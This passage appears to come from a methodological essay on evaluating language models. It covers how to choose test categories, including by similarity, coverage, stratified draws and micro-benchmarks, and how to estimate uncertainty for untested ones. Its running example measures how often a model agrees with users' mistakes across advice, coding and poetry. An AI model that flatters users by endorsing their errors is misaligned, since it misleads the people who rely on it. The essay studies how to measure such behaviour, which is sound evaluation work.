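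A sensible rule is to split a category when the evaluator can test enough items in each part and either has reason to expect different rates in the parts or the claim refers to one of them. With a hierarchy like the one in *AIR-Bench 2024*, the evaluator can test at a fine level and report at a broader one. The evaluator should choose the level and the weights before seeing any results, because they could otherwise report Model A's average as 9.5%, 12%, 15% or 17.6% from the same answers.

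## Measuring similarity and selecting the set to test

After dividing the population and fixing the weights, the evaluator has to decide which categories to test. Unlike in the running example, a real evaluator has to measure each similarity, and two methods can give quite different similarity tables for the same categories.

### Ways to measure how alike two categories are

*Human ratings.* The evaluator can ask people to rate every pair of categories. Six categories make only 15 pairs, but the 314 risk categories in *AIR-Bench 2024* make 49,141. Sorting cards into groups, as the students and the Itza' did with animals, is much quicker. Ratings draw on what people know about the subjects, and the evaluator can collect them before running any model. However, people may disagree, as they did about whether penguins are more like eagles or polar bears.

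A program can measure text similarity between test items using embeddings or BM25, an older search-engine formula that scores two texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. Both methods take little compute and need only the items themselves. They capture subject and phrasing, so two categories written from the same template will look alike even if the model treats them differently.

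*Correlation across models.* If scores for many models are available, the evaluator can count two categories as similar when the same models do well on both. This method relies on models' actual behaviour and needs no extra testing if the scores are already published. But a precise estimate requires many models. With ten, a measured correlation of .5 has a 95% confidence interval from about −.2 to .9, and with a hundred it still runs from about .3 to .6. Stronger models also tend to do better at everything, which makes all the categories look related unless the evaluator first subtracts each model's overall average. And two categories can have a correlation of 1 even if every model's rate is 20 points higher in one of them, so a high correlation is better evidence for a claim about how models rank than for a claim about an average.

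The correlations may not hold for a new model either. *Anchor Points* (2023), which describes a way to pick a few representative test items, found that correlations measured on one group of models did not always generalise well to other models. It recommends measuring the correlations on a diverse group of models.

In *BENTO*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) measured whether worked examples of one task help a model with another. They put a few solved questions from one subject into the prompt, then asked questions from a second subject and recorded the score. They did this for all 3,249 combinations of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Because some subjects are easier than others, they subtracted each target subject's average score. Each subject then had a row of 57 numbers that showed which subjects its examples helped.

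Two subjects count as similar if their rows are alike, meaning that examples from each help with the same other subjects. Medical examples therefore don't have to help with nutrition questions for the two subjects to be similar. The method needs only one model and no training, but it needs many more model answers than the other measures if nobody has run the model before.

*Internal activations.* Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning More from Less*, compared test items by the internal activity of models answering them. They recorded the last layer's activity in ten models at the end of each answer. They then trained a small network to compress each model's activity on an item into 32 numbers, from which a simple classifier could predict whether the answer was correct. They averaged these numbers over the ten models to get one list per item. An evaluator could average the lists within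 each category to compare categories, but would need models whose internal activity they can record.

This method captures whatever helps the network predict correct answers. On one benchmark, the main dimension correlated with item difficulty at about .46. Two items can therefore look alike partly because both are difficult. The items still clustered by type of task after Zhang and colleagues allowed for difficulty, so the measure doesn't reflect difficulty alone.

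Similarity measures can disagree, and the disagreements can be hard to interpret. When Zhao and colleagues clustered the MMLU subjects by transfer, the three history subjects grouped together, as expected, but "professional law" grouped with biology. They interpret this as a connection that the subject names don't reveal, but it could also be noise or reflect something like question length. An evaluator who wants to know whether a behaviour extends to legal advice has no reason to trust the transfer measure over a lawyer's opinion until someone has checked which one better predicts the behaviour. Until then, the evaluator can build the table both ways and see whether the choice of test categories changes.

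### Rules for choosing the set

Suppose the evaluator can test three of the six categories in the running example.

In a *random draw*, the evaluator gives every set of three categories the same chance of being selected. Coverage averages .75 across these sets and ranges from .57, for the three kinds of advice, to .85. Over many draws, the average rate in the tested categories would equal Model A's true average of 15%, but any one draw would typically miss it by about 5 percentage points.

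*Stratified draw.* The evaluator divides the categories into groups, called strata, such as advice, coding and poetry, then draws one category at random from each group and weights its result by the group's size. Both coding categories have a rate of 2% and poetry has 8%, so the estimate depends only on which advice category is drawn. It is 17% with medical advice, 16% with nutrition and 12% with legal. These estimates average exactly 15%, and the typical error is only about 2 points.

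*Nearest to the cluster centres.* The evaluator clusters the categories and tests the most central one in each cluster. With three clusters, these are medical advice, Python or SQL, and poetry. With the same weights as before, the estimate for Model A is always 17%. This is a decent estimate, but because the categories aren't chosen at random, the evaluator can't use random sampling theory to calculate how far off it might be.

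*Greatest mutual distance.* The evaluator starts with the least similar pair, then keeps adding the category that is furthest from its nearest neighbour in the set. This fits the everyday meaning of "diverse", but it can go wrong when the set is small. Eight pairs in the running example tie for first place with a similarity of .1:

| Tied pairs | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Medical with Python or SQL | .72 |
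| Nutrition with Python or SQL | .70 |
| Legal with Python or SQL | .65 |
| Poetry with Python or SQL | .57 |

Python and poetry, the dissimilar pair mentioned earlier, have lower coverage than the .59 average for two categories drawn at random. Distance rules favour outliers like poetry, which are useful for finding where a behaviour stops but not for representing the other categories.

*Greatest coverage.* The evaluator looks for the set that leaves every category as close as possible to a tested one. Zhao and colleagues do this with the *facility-location function*, named after the problem of placing warehouses near customers:

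f(tested set) = the sum, over every category g in the population, of the largest similarity between g and any tested category

This is the coverage term from the similarity-coverage model multiplied by the number of categories. For medical advice and Python, f is 4.3, and dividing it by the 6 categories gives the coverage of .72 calculated earlier. Psychologists proposed the coverage term to describe how convincing people find arguments about animals, but the same formula is also a standard tool for deciding where to place warehouses.

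Checking every possible set soon becomes impractical. There are about 43 billion ways to choose ten subjects from the 57 in MMLU. The *greedy algorithm* avoids this by choosing one category at a time:

1. Calculate how much f would rise if each untested category joined the set.
2. Add the category that gives the largest rise.
3. Repeat until the set is as large as the budget allows.

Choosing ten of 57 subjects this way takes only 525 of these calculations. The table shows how much f rises at each step in the running example.

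| Step | Medical | Nutrition | Legal | Python | SQL | Poetry | Choice | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 | Medical | .45 |
| 2 | – | .2 | .5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | .8 | Python or SQL | .72 |
| 3 | – | .2 | .5 | – | .2 | .8 | Poetry | .85 |
| 4 | – | .2 | .5 | – | .2 | – | Legal | .93 |

(Steps 3 and 4 assume that the evaluator broke the tie in favour of Python.)

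Nutrition advice would have been almost as good as medical advice in the first step, but it adds only 0.2 once medical advice is in the set. A category never adds more to a set than it would add to a subset of that set. Functions with this property are called *submodular*, and Nemhauser and others proved in 1978 that for functions like f the greedy algorithm always reaches at least 63% of the best possible value. In the running example, it finds the best pair and the best set of three.

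The evaluator can also weight each category in the sum, for example by its share of requests. Suppose Python and SQL each make up 45% of requests and the other four categories 2.5% each. The greedy algorithm then chooses Python first and SQL second, because a small improvement in covering SQL counts for more than a large improvement in covering advice. This selection suits a claim about the average request, but it would be a poor basis for a claim about the worst category because it includes none of the advice categories, where Model A's rates are highest. A test meant to support both kinds of claim may therefore need two sets of categories.

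### How social scientists choose sites for experiments

Economists and political scientists face a similar problem when they test a policy in a few towns or schools and want to know its effect elsewhere. *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (2022) explains that participation in most trials is voluntary, and researchers recruit the sites they can get. Districts in American education trials have tended to be larger, more urban and more disadvantaged than average. This biases the estimated effect if a site's chance of taking part is related to how well the policy works there. One proposed remedy is to select sites by stratified random sampling.

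An evaluator makes the same mistake by testing only categories that are easy to score. Python code can be scored by running tests, but medical advice needs an expert to read it. If models also agree with mistakes less often when the answer is easy to check, a test set of easily scored categories will underestimate the rate.

Random draws are less attractive when researchers can run an experiment at only a few sites, and several methods choose the sites deliberately. *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* (2024) presents a method for selecting the sites that minimise the total distance from every site to its nearest chosen one. If distance is one minus similarity, this is the same as maximising coverage.

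Naoki Egami and Diana Lee propose a different rule, called *synthetic purposive sampling*, which chooses sites so that weighted averages of them resemble the sites left out. An evaluator could apply it to test categories by scoring each from 0 to 10 on how much the answer depends on the user's circumstances and how much on exact wording. In an invented example, medical advice scores 8 and 2, Python scores 2 and 8, and legal advice scores 5 and 5. An equal mixture of medical advice and Python matches legal advice exactly, although neither is very close to it alone.

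Under a coverage rule, the evaluator would compare legal advice only with medical advice, its nearest tested category, and might expect Model A to agree with mistakes 30% of the time. Averaging the rates for medical advice and Python equally gives 16%, which is closer to the true rate of 20%. The average works well here because the behaviour varies roughly in proportion to the two features. If the behaviour appeared only above some level of personal detail, the average could be badly wrong.

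Mixtures also can't represent a category outside the range of the tested ones. If poetry scored 1 on both features, no mixture of medical advice and Python would come close, because the two scores of any such mixture add up to 10. The rule therefore tends to favour categories towards the edges of the population, whereas coverage favours central ones. The rule requires the evaluator to know which features matter, as does Sloman's feature-based model.

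In *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (2024), researchers use a Bayesian method to decide where to run new experiments based on evidence from earlier ones. In *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025), they name in advance a way in which the target population might differ from the sites, then choose sites to protect against the worst case in that direction. For example, an evaluator who expects customers to start having much longer conversations could choose test categories with that change in mind.

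A deliberately chosen set does not always give better predictions than a random one. *AExGym* (2024) simulated choosing a few sites and then predicting whether a policy would help or harm in the others. One method used the sites' features to choose the set expected to be most informative, and its predictions were correct less often than those from randomly chosen sites. This is only one dataset, but it shows the risk of relying on features that may have little to do with the outcome being predicted.

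### Early tests on language-model benchmarks

Researchers can test selection rules more thoroughly on benchmarks because they already know the models' full results. They use only the selected part and check how well it reproduces the full results.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, gathered 56,143 results from BIG-bench, a collection of tasks written by many researchers. The results covered 313 tasks and 51 models from six families. They trained a small neural network to predict missing results, then looked for sets of tasks from which it could predict a new model family's scores on the remaining tasks.

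BIG-bench Hard, a popular set of 24 BIG-bench tasks, represented the other tasks poorly. A typical random set of 16 tasks was just as informative, and so was a set of 8 chosen as the best of 5,000 random sets. BIG-bench Hard was never meant to be representative, because its tasks were chosen for being difficult for models. But anyone who used it to judge a model's general ability would have run more tasks without learning more. In one case, the scores recovered from it put two models in the wrong order.

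The study's best evidence for diversity comes from clustering. Ye and colleagues clustered the tasks by how the network represented them, then took the task nearest the centre of each cluster. These sets matched or beat the best of the 5,000 random ones, even though the clustering method did not directly optimise for good predictions. The sets improved further when the researchers considered only tasks that had also been useful in the random search, so a good set needs informative tasks as well as varied ones.

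Greedy search was unstable and sometimes did worse when it could add more tasks. It chose tasks to improve predictions rather than coverage, so the 63% guarantee did not apply. With only six model families, three of them closely related, a set that suited one family could easily fail on another.

Zhao and colleagues tested the facility-location rule a year later. They chose up to ten of the 57 MMLU subjects and used a model's score on these to estimate its score on the whole exam. The table gives the typical error across nine models, as a percentage of the true score. The "local" versions keep mainly the similarities between close neighbours, while the "full" version keeps all of them.

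| How they chose the subjects | 1 subject | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random (average of 1,000 draws) | 22.8 | 14.4 | 11.8 | 10.0 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4's picks, from the names alone | 21.3 | 9.3 | 5.6 | 18.0 | 13.5 |
| Coverage, text similarity (local) | 7.4 | 21.7 | 20.5 | 21.3 | 17.6 |
| Coverage, transfer (local) | 5.1 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 16.8 | 11.3 |
| Coverage, transfer (full) | 12.3 | 17.7 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 2.6 |

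At best, three subjects can be used to estimate the score on all 57 with an error of about 3%. But the full version had an error of 17.7% with three subjects, which is worse than a random draw. With ten subjects, the full version did better than the local version, which did worse than random. Zhao and colleagues explain that local similarities matter more in small sets and distant ones in larger sets. That may be right, but an evaluator choosing a version before seeing any results would not have known at what set size to switch.

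Results on FLAN, a set of 66 more varied tasks, were even less stable. The local version's error was 7% with four tasks and 144% with five. Replacing the facility-location rule with a standard clustering method made little difference, but changing the measure of similarity made a large one. So improving the similarity table is probably a better use of an evaluator's time than refining the selection algorithm.

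Part of the instability may arise because the method averages scores on the chosen subjects, which assumes that they are about as difficult as the rest. The error rose from 3.4% to 16% when GPT-4 chose professional law as its seventh subject. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 misunderstanding how law relates to the other subjects. But adding any unusually hard subject would lower the average, however well it represented similar subjects. A set can have excellent coverage and still give a poor estimate if the method doesn't weight or adjust the results.

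### Why random sets do nearly as well

Most later work has chosen individual test items instead of whole tasks. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested whether very small sets of items rank models in the same order as the full benchmark. It measured how far apart two models' scores on the full benchmark must be before the small set ranks them correctly at least 80% of the time.

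The gap had to be 20 points with ten random items from MMLU, and 12.5 points with ten items chosen by tinyBenchmarks, a method that clusters items by estimated difficulty and related properties. With 500 items, the gap had to be only 2 points with either method. On the three larger benchmarks in the study, random choice became competitive at around 250 items. Yauney and colleagues report that their analysis also holds for a method that selects whole subtasks.

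Careful selection thus helps most when the set is tiny, but even a well-chosen tiny set can't separate similar models. Among 32 models of the same size, 51% of pairs differed by no more than 5 points on a harder version of MMLU, and no method could reliably rank the two models in those pairs with 25 items.

Clustering can also fail when the selected set is larger. The method from *Anchor Points* did best with ten items but worst with 1,000. With 1,000, 47% of its clusters contained a single item, while the largest tenth of the clusters held half of the benchmark, so some chosen items had to represent dozens of others. An evaluator can check for this by counting how many untested categories each tested one represents.

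Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, explain why random sets usually work and occasionally fail badly. Most random sets are about as hard as the full benchmark, but a few happen to be much easier or harder. Because models tend to fail on the same items, an easy set raises all their scores together. The typical size of this shared error is:

shared error = c × σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / M)

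c = √((N − k) / (k × (N − 1)))

N is the number of items in the benchmark, k is the number chosen, and M is the number of models. σ is the standard deviation of a model's scores across items, and ρ is the average correlation between two models' scores across items.

Suppose an evaluator draws 100 of 1,000 items to test 50 models, each of which gets 30% of the items right, so σ is .46. If the models failed on unrelated items (ρ = 0), the shared error would be about 0.6 percentage points. If ρ is .4, the shared error is about 2.8 points, and testing more models hardly reduces it because they would tend to fail on the same items. The shared error matters much less for a ranking.

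These results are less reassuring for someone choosing categories. Applying the same formula to Model A's six rates instead of item scores gives a σ of 11.6 points and a typical error of 5.2 points when three of the six are drawn at random. Drawing ten from 100 categories with the same spread would still give an error of 3.5 points. Random sets do well on benchmarks partly because they contain hundreds of items. An evaluator who can test only three or ten categories has more to gain from choosing them deliberately, and should at least stratify.

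Ling and colleagues also propose a cheap way to avoid the worst random sets, which they call BestRand:

1. Draw a large pool of items at random and run a few cheap "probe" models on it.
2. Record each probe model's average score on the pool.
3. Draw many small sets from the pool at random.
4. Keep the set on which the probe models' averages are closest to their averages on the whole pool.

The table shows the average error in points on benchmarks of three kinds, averaged over sets containing from 2% to 50% of the items.

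| Method | 44 text benchmarks | 16 multimodal | 10 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor Points | 6.52 | 6.53 | 8.26 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 3.65 | 3.40 | 6.27 |
| Random | 3.47 | 3.24 | 6.14 |
| BestRand | 2.92 | 2.87 | 5.43 |

Plain random choice beat both of the older methods in all three groups, and BestRand improved on it by about half a point. These are its inventors' own figures, but a gain this small is believable, and the procedure would work for categories too. The evaluator would run a few cheap models on every category, then choose a set that reproduces their overall averages. Each of these models needs to show the behaviour more in some categories than in others. Model B would be useless here because it agrees with mistakes 10% of the time in every category, so any set would match its average.

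### Selection as regression

In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) separate choosing the items from turning their results into an estimate, two steps that other methods often combine. They choose items with *minimum redundancy maximum relevance*, which starts with the item that gives the most information about models' total scores, then repeatedly adds the item with the highest ratio of relevance to redundancy. Relevance is how much information the item gives about the total score, and redundancy is its average overlap with the items already chosen.

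This resembles the greedy coverage algorithm, since both avoid items that add little to the current set. But coverage favours items that are close to other items, while relevance favours items that predict the total. A question that every model gets right can be typical of its benchmark but has no relevance, because it does not separate the models.

The second step is a regression that predicts a model's full score from its results on the chosen items. With data from 30 models, the two steps together gave smaller errors and better rankings than the other methods on benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers. Regression also improved the estimates from sets chosen by older methods, which suggests that some of those methods selected reasonable items but averaged the results badly.

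The method did poorly when there were too few models to learn from, which is often the case for a new behaviour because nobody has tested earlier models for it. Internal activations may help because they contain more information than a list of right and wrong answers. With ten models to learn from and 20 items from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Zhang and colleagues reached a rank correlation of .872 with the full results, compared with .815 for random items. With 50 items, the advantage was smaller (.938 compared with .917).

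### Testing models unlike those used to choose the set

All these methods rely on past models to choose informative items. If the model under test is much stronger, it may answer every chosen item correctly, and the evaluator will learn only that its score is high. Bowyer and colleagues found that their regression tended to underestimate the best models and overestimate the worst. They advise against using their sets for models significantly better or worse than those used to build the sets.

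They also tried predicting the scores of stronger models from data on weaker ones. *Prediction-powered inference* did best at this, though it had done less well when the models were similar. It predicts the new model's result on every item, then uses the items the model has answered to estimate the average error of those predictions and correct for it. The correction works if the answered items are a random sample. If they were chosen because they were informative about older models, the average error may be different on the items left out.

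Ling and colleagues tested BestRand on models from different families, from later dates and with scores in a different range. Its error was on average 21.8% lower than that of competing methods, so a method can keep some randomness in the choice and still benefit from selection.

A model with a newly acquired behaviour may differ from earlier models just as much as a stronger one does. In past models, results for medical and nutrition advice might always have risen and fallen together, but further training on medical data could change one without the other. The evaluator can prepare for this by choosing most of the test categories for coverage and drawing one or two more at random from the rest. If results in the random categories are far from those predicted using the chosen ones, the similarity table probably doesn't fit the new model.

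## Estimating results in untested categories and their uncertainty

After testing, the evaluator has to estimate the behaviour's rate in the untested categories and say how far off the estimate could be.

### A model with two levels

The simplest approach treats the tested categories as a random draw from a large population. Each category has its own true rate, and these rates vary around the population average. Within a category, the results of single items vary around that category's true rate. If the evaluator tests equally many items in each of k categories and averages the results, the error is:

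variance of the estimate = B / k + W / n

B is the between-category variance, which measures how much the true rate varies across categories. W is the average variance among items in the same category, and n is the total number of items. The square root of the result is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the estimate and the true average.

Suppose the population average is .3 and the true rates have a standard deviation of .2, so B is .2² = .04. A yes-or-no result with an average of .3 has a total variance of .3 × .7 = .21, which leaves .17 for W. With 1,000 items, the standard errors are:

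| Categories | B / k | W / n | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .04 | .00017 | .20 |
| 4 | .01 | .00017 | .10 |
| 20 | .002 | .00017 | .05 |

Almost all of the error comes from the choice of categories. Testing 10,000 items in the same four categories would leave the standard error at .10, while testing 100 items, five in each of 20 categories, would reduce it to .06.

In practice, an evaluator doesn't know B or W, but can estimate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the category results by √k. Suppose the results in four categories are 10%, 20%, 40% and 50%. Their average is 30%, their standard deviation is 18 points and the standard error is 9 points. Four results give only a rough estimate of the spread, so a 95% interval has to extend 3.18 standard errors either way instead of the usual 1.96, from about 1% to 59%. Ignoring the categories and treating the 1,000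 answers as independent would give an interval from 27% to 33%, which is far too narrow for a claim about the population.

(The formula assumes that the population is much larger than the test set. An evaluator who tests all six categories of the running example has no between-category error left.)

Adding categories improves the estimate of the average much more than the estimate for any one untested category. Even if the evaluator knew that the population average was exactly .3, the rate in a new category would still typically differ from it by .2. The cheapest remedy is to test a few items there. The model then gives a compromise between the population average and the new result:

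estimate = average + w × (new result − average), where w = B / (B + W / items)

With ten items, w is .04 / (.04 + .017) = .7. If five of the ten answers show the behaviour, the estimate is .3 + .7 × .2 = .44. The ten items reduce the typical error from .20 to .11.

### Random and fixed categories

Psychologists and education researchers have long split up measurement error in this way. Cronbach and colleagues set out the method, called *generalizability theory*, in 1972. A *generalizability study* estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, such as tasks or graders. A *decision study* then uses those estimates to project how reliable other designs would be. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which audits the brands that chatbots recommend, uses a decision study to work out whether an audit needs more repeated queries, more models or both. The comparison of 4 and 20 categories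 above is a small decision study.

Researchers using generalizability theory must declare whether each source of variation is random or fixed. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats its writing tasks as random, because they stand for a larger set of possible tasks. But it treats the two types of task as fixed, because every version of the test would include the same two. Its conclusions can therefore extend to new tasks of those types but not to a third type.

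More testing doesn't average out the effect of a fixed choice. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes this point about scoring methods, and it also applies to test categories. If an evaluator picks medical advice and Python by hand, those categories are fixed, and the way they were chosen doesn't justify dividing B by 2.

Researchers sometimes calculate the interval anyway and state the assumption behind it. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, gives intervals based on the assumption that its 225 short scenarios are a representative sample from a broader domain. Stating the assumption lets readers judge it, but doesn't make the scenarios representative.

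The theory also distinguishes claims about rankings from claims about averages. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) calculates both *relative* reliability, which concerns differences between the things being measured, and *absolute* reliability, which also counts errors that shift all of them together without changing their order.

### Related categories count for less

The two-level formula also assumes that the categories' rates are independent. Suppose instead that the evaluator tests 20 categories in 4 families of 5, and that true rates within a family have a correlation of .6. The *effective number* of categories is the number of independent ones that would give the same precision:

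effective number = k / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of categories in each family and r is the correlation. The 20 categories are equivalent to 20 / (1 + 4 × .6) = 5.9 independent ones. The table compares this design with others, using the same B and W and 1,000 items for each.

| Design | Categories | Effective number | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 families of 5 | 20 | 5.9 | .08 |
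| 4 families of 25 | 100 | 6.5 | .08 |
| 10 families of 2 | 20 | 12.5 | .06 |
| 20 families of 1 | 20 | 20 | .05 |

Testing 100 categories instead of 20 barely improves the estimate if they all come from the same four families. Spreading the original 20 over more families helps much more, which is the statistical argument for diverse categories.

These standard errors apply if the four families are a random sample from many. If the four make up the whole population in equal parts, and the evaluator draws five categories at random from each, differences between families add no error. Only the remaining 40% of B adds error, and the standard error falls to .03. The 1,000 answers can therefore give a fairly precise estimate for these four families but only a rough one for families in general.

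An evaluator who doesn't know the correlation can average the results within each family and calculate the standard error from the family averages. With four families, this gives a wide interval, but it avoids counting the 20 categories as independent evidence.

### Does testing many tasks give a guarantee?

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators should measure how general a model's abilities are by testing it on many tasks. They support this with a theorem that they claim shows the possible error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nm) when an evaluator tests n tasks with m items each, compared with 1/√m for one task. The guarantee about performance on the whole environment of tasks would then be √n times stronger.

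The proof assumes that the tasks are independent draws from a fixed distribution. It then adds the error from having a limited number of items per task (m), which shrinks as 1/√m, to the error from having a limited number of tasks (n), which shrinks only as 1/√n. The final formula leaves out the error from the limited number of tasks. If it were correct, an evaluator could test two tasks with a huge number of items and learn the average over all tasks almost exactly, which is possible only if the model does equally well on every task.

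In the two-level model, with 20 categories of 50 items each, the standard error is .013 from items alone but .047 when variation between categories is included. The standard error does shrink by a factor of √n in this model, since one category of 50 items has a standard error of .21, and dividing by √20 gives .047. But the .21 includes the differences between tasks, which the final formula omits.

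The theorem's guarantee also depends on the number of independently drawn tasks, not on their diversity, and independent draws can easily include similar tasks. The guarantee doesn't cover tasks that an evaluator picks because they are dissimilar, since those are not independent draws. The argument therefore supports drawing many tasks at random.

### When every tested category is clean

Suppose the evaluator draws k categories at random and finds no case of the behaviour in any of them. If a share p of the population has the behaviour, the chance of this result is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

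upper bound = 1 − .05^(1/k)

With 10 clean categories, up to 26% of the categories in the population could still have the behaviour. With 20, the bound is 14%. The evaluator needs 59 clean categories to get the bound below 5%, and more than that to support a claim about the worst category, because a 5% bound still allows five affected categories in a population of 100.

These figures assume that the test would detect the behaviour wherever it occurs. If the behaviour has a true rate of 10% in a category, 20 items will miss it 12% of the time. Allowing for this raises the bound for 20 clean categories from 14% to 16%. If the evaluator also wants to catch rates as low as 5%, the bound rises to 22%. Related categories also raise the bound, to roughly 40% if the 20 are worth only about six independent ones.

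The bounds hold only if categories are drawn at random, because a random draw gives every affected category a chance to appear. Suppose 30 of 100 categories have the behaviour, and all 30 consist of requests in languages other than English. A random draw of 20 categories will miss all 30 less than once in 1,000 times, while a hand-picked set of 20 very different subjects, all in English, will miss them every time. Finding no sign of the behaviour in the hand-picked set therefore gives no bound on the share of categories affected, even though that set may look more diverse.

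In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) report an interval that depends on a similar assumption. They checked whether rankings of language models had certain properties in each of the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam. Where a property held in all 57, their 95% interval for the chance that it holds in a given subject ran from .937 to 1. They explain that this treats the subjects as draws from a hypothetical population of benchmarks like MMLU. The arithmetic is correct, but someone chose those subjects for an exam, so the population is hard to identify.

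An evaluator who picked categories by hand could still use the bounds if each chosen category was at least as likely to show the behaviour as one drawn at random, regardless of the results in the others. People who are good at finding problems might meet this condition, but they would need a record of finding similar behaviours, because a confident guess about where a new behaviour will appear can be wrong.

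Another assumption uses the similarity table directly. Suppose the rates in two categories never differ by more than 40 percentage points × (1 − similarity). If the true rate is 0 in medical advice, Python and poetry, it can be at most 8% in nutrition advice and SQL and at most 20% in legal advice. The average over all six categories is then at most 6%, which equals 40 × (1 − .85), where .85 is the coverage of the three tested categories. Under this assumption, better coverage gives a tighter bound on the average, and the evaluator also gets a bound for each category.

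The limit of 40 points per unit of dissimilarity has to come from evidence about the behaviour. It holds for Model A, whose steepest change, between medical advice and Python, is 31. It might fail for a model whose developer had trained it further on only legal documents.

### Leaving out one category at a time

The evaluator can test a prediction method on the categories they already have:

1. Set aside one tested category.
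2. Fit the prediction using only the other categories.
3. Predict the rate in the category set aside, and record the error.
4. Repeat for every tested category, then average the errors.

This is a *leave-one-category-out check*. The evaluator must refit everything without the held-out category, including any weights or similarities estimated from the results. Otherwise, information from that category leaks into the prediction and makes the method look better than it is.

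Suppose the evaluator knows Model A's rates in all six categories and compares two methods of predicting the rate in a category left out of the data. One method averages the rates in the remaining categories. The other uses the rate in the most similar remaining category, or the average if several tie. The table gives each method's average error in percentage points, first leaving out one category at a time and then a whole family (advice, coding or poetry).

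| Held out | Average of the others | Most similar category |
|---|---|---|
| One category | 13.2 | 5.3 |
| Its whole family | 18.9 | 18.5 |

The similarity table seems very useful in the first check, because nutrition advice predicts medical advice and SQL predicts Python. When the whole family is missing, the table is hardly better than a plain average. The evaluator should therefore hold out categories that are as far from the rest as the untested ones are. Holding out SQL is a fair check for predicting a new kind of coding, but for a field unlike any of the six, only the second row is relevant.

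In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) used this check on a model that detects when an AI agent breaks a rule while using a website. They trained it on four kinds of site, such as shopping and maps, then tested it on a fifth. Over five rounds, its accuracy averaged 93.3% on the kinds of site it had trained on and 90.8% on the held-out kinds.

The small drop is good evidence that the detector did not depend on patterns specific to one site. However, the researchers used one language model to draft the rules for all five kinds of site and another to label most of the examples. The detector could have learned patterns that these models left across all five kinds, and holding out one kind would not reveal this.

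Descriptions of the categories can help when no similar category is available. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, tested models on the same school mathematics problems in 15 languages, so each language acts as a category. They described each language by features such as how much web text exists in it and how far its grammar is from that of English. They used these features and features of the models, such as size, to predict a model's score in an unseen language to within 6.0 percentage points. Adding results from ten problem templates in that language reduced the error to 4.19 points.

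Their statistical model explained 92% of the variation between languages but only 23% of the *model-by-language* variation, which is how much better or worse a particular model does in a language than expected from its general strength and the language's difficulty. Predicting that a language will be hard for models in general is evidently much easier than predicting that one model will have unusual trouble with it. Evaluators looking for a newly acquired behaviour are usually interested in how one model departs from the general pattern.

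### Known tasks and unseen tasks

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) distinguish *interpolation*, which predicts a model's results on new items from tasks it has already attempted, from *extrapolation*, which predicts its results on different tasks. Earlier work often treated the two as one. They collected answers from 65 models to 109,564 items in 163 tasks, then repeatedly set aside ten models for testing.

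Their method is a *latent-factor model*, which explains many scores by a few underlying abilities. It gives each model one general ability and three more specific ones. Leaving aside some technical details, the chance of a correct answer rises with:

a × (G + s₁k₁ + s₂k₂ + s₃k₃ − d)

G is the model's general ability and the s values are its specific abilities. The k values are how much the item depends on each specific ability, d is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. The evaluator estimates the abilities from a few answers, then uses the a, k and d values of the untested items to predict the model's answers to them.

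With 16 well-chosen items, the average prediction error on 112 held-out tasks was below 7 percentage points, and with 128 items it was below 6. For the same number of items, predictions generally improved when the items came from more tasks, which supports spreading a small number of items across many tasks.

Only the models under test had not seen the held-out tasks. The other 55 models had already answered every item in them, which is how Krumdick and colleagues knew the items' difficulty. They also split the tasks at random, so closely related tasks from one benchmark could fall on both sides of the split. The result therefore applies to new models on well-studied tasks.

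In *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification*, Johnson and Abshire (2026) used 53 tests to evaluate 105 configurations of AI agents that control a microscope. They trained a statistical model to predict whether a configuration would pass a test, and measured its success by ROC-AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen pass a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. A ROC-AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

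The statistical model's ROC-AUC was .78 for new configurations on known tests, but .55 for tests it had not seen. On known tests, the strongest predictor was which test the agent was taking. The statistical model had learned which tests were easy and which were hard, and that doesn't help with a new test.

The two figures differ in more than whether the test was known, because Johnson and Abshire also removed the test's identity from the inputs in the second case. They had little choice, since the name of a new test predicts nothing. But this left the statistical model with only the agent's settings and no description of the new test, so it had almost no way to estimate the test's difficulty. The .55 shows that those settings don't predict success across unrelated tests. A good description of each test might still have helped, as the languages' features did for Enevoldsen and colleagues.

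Latent-factor models can also mislead about what the categories have in common. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that the dominant factor in language-model scores often reflects model size. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, and those abilities, together with measurement error, determine the scores. It predicted results on new benchmarks better than existing methods that did not separate size from ability this way.

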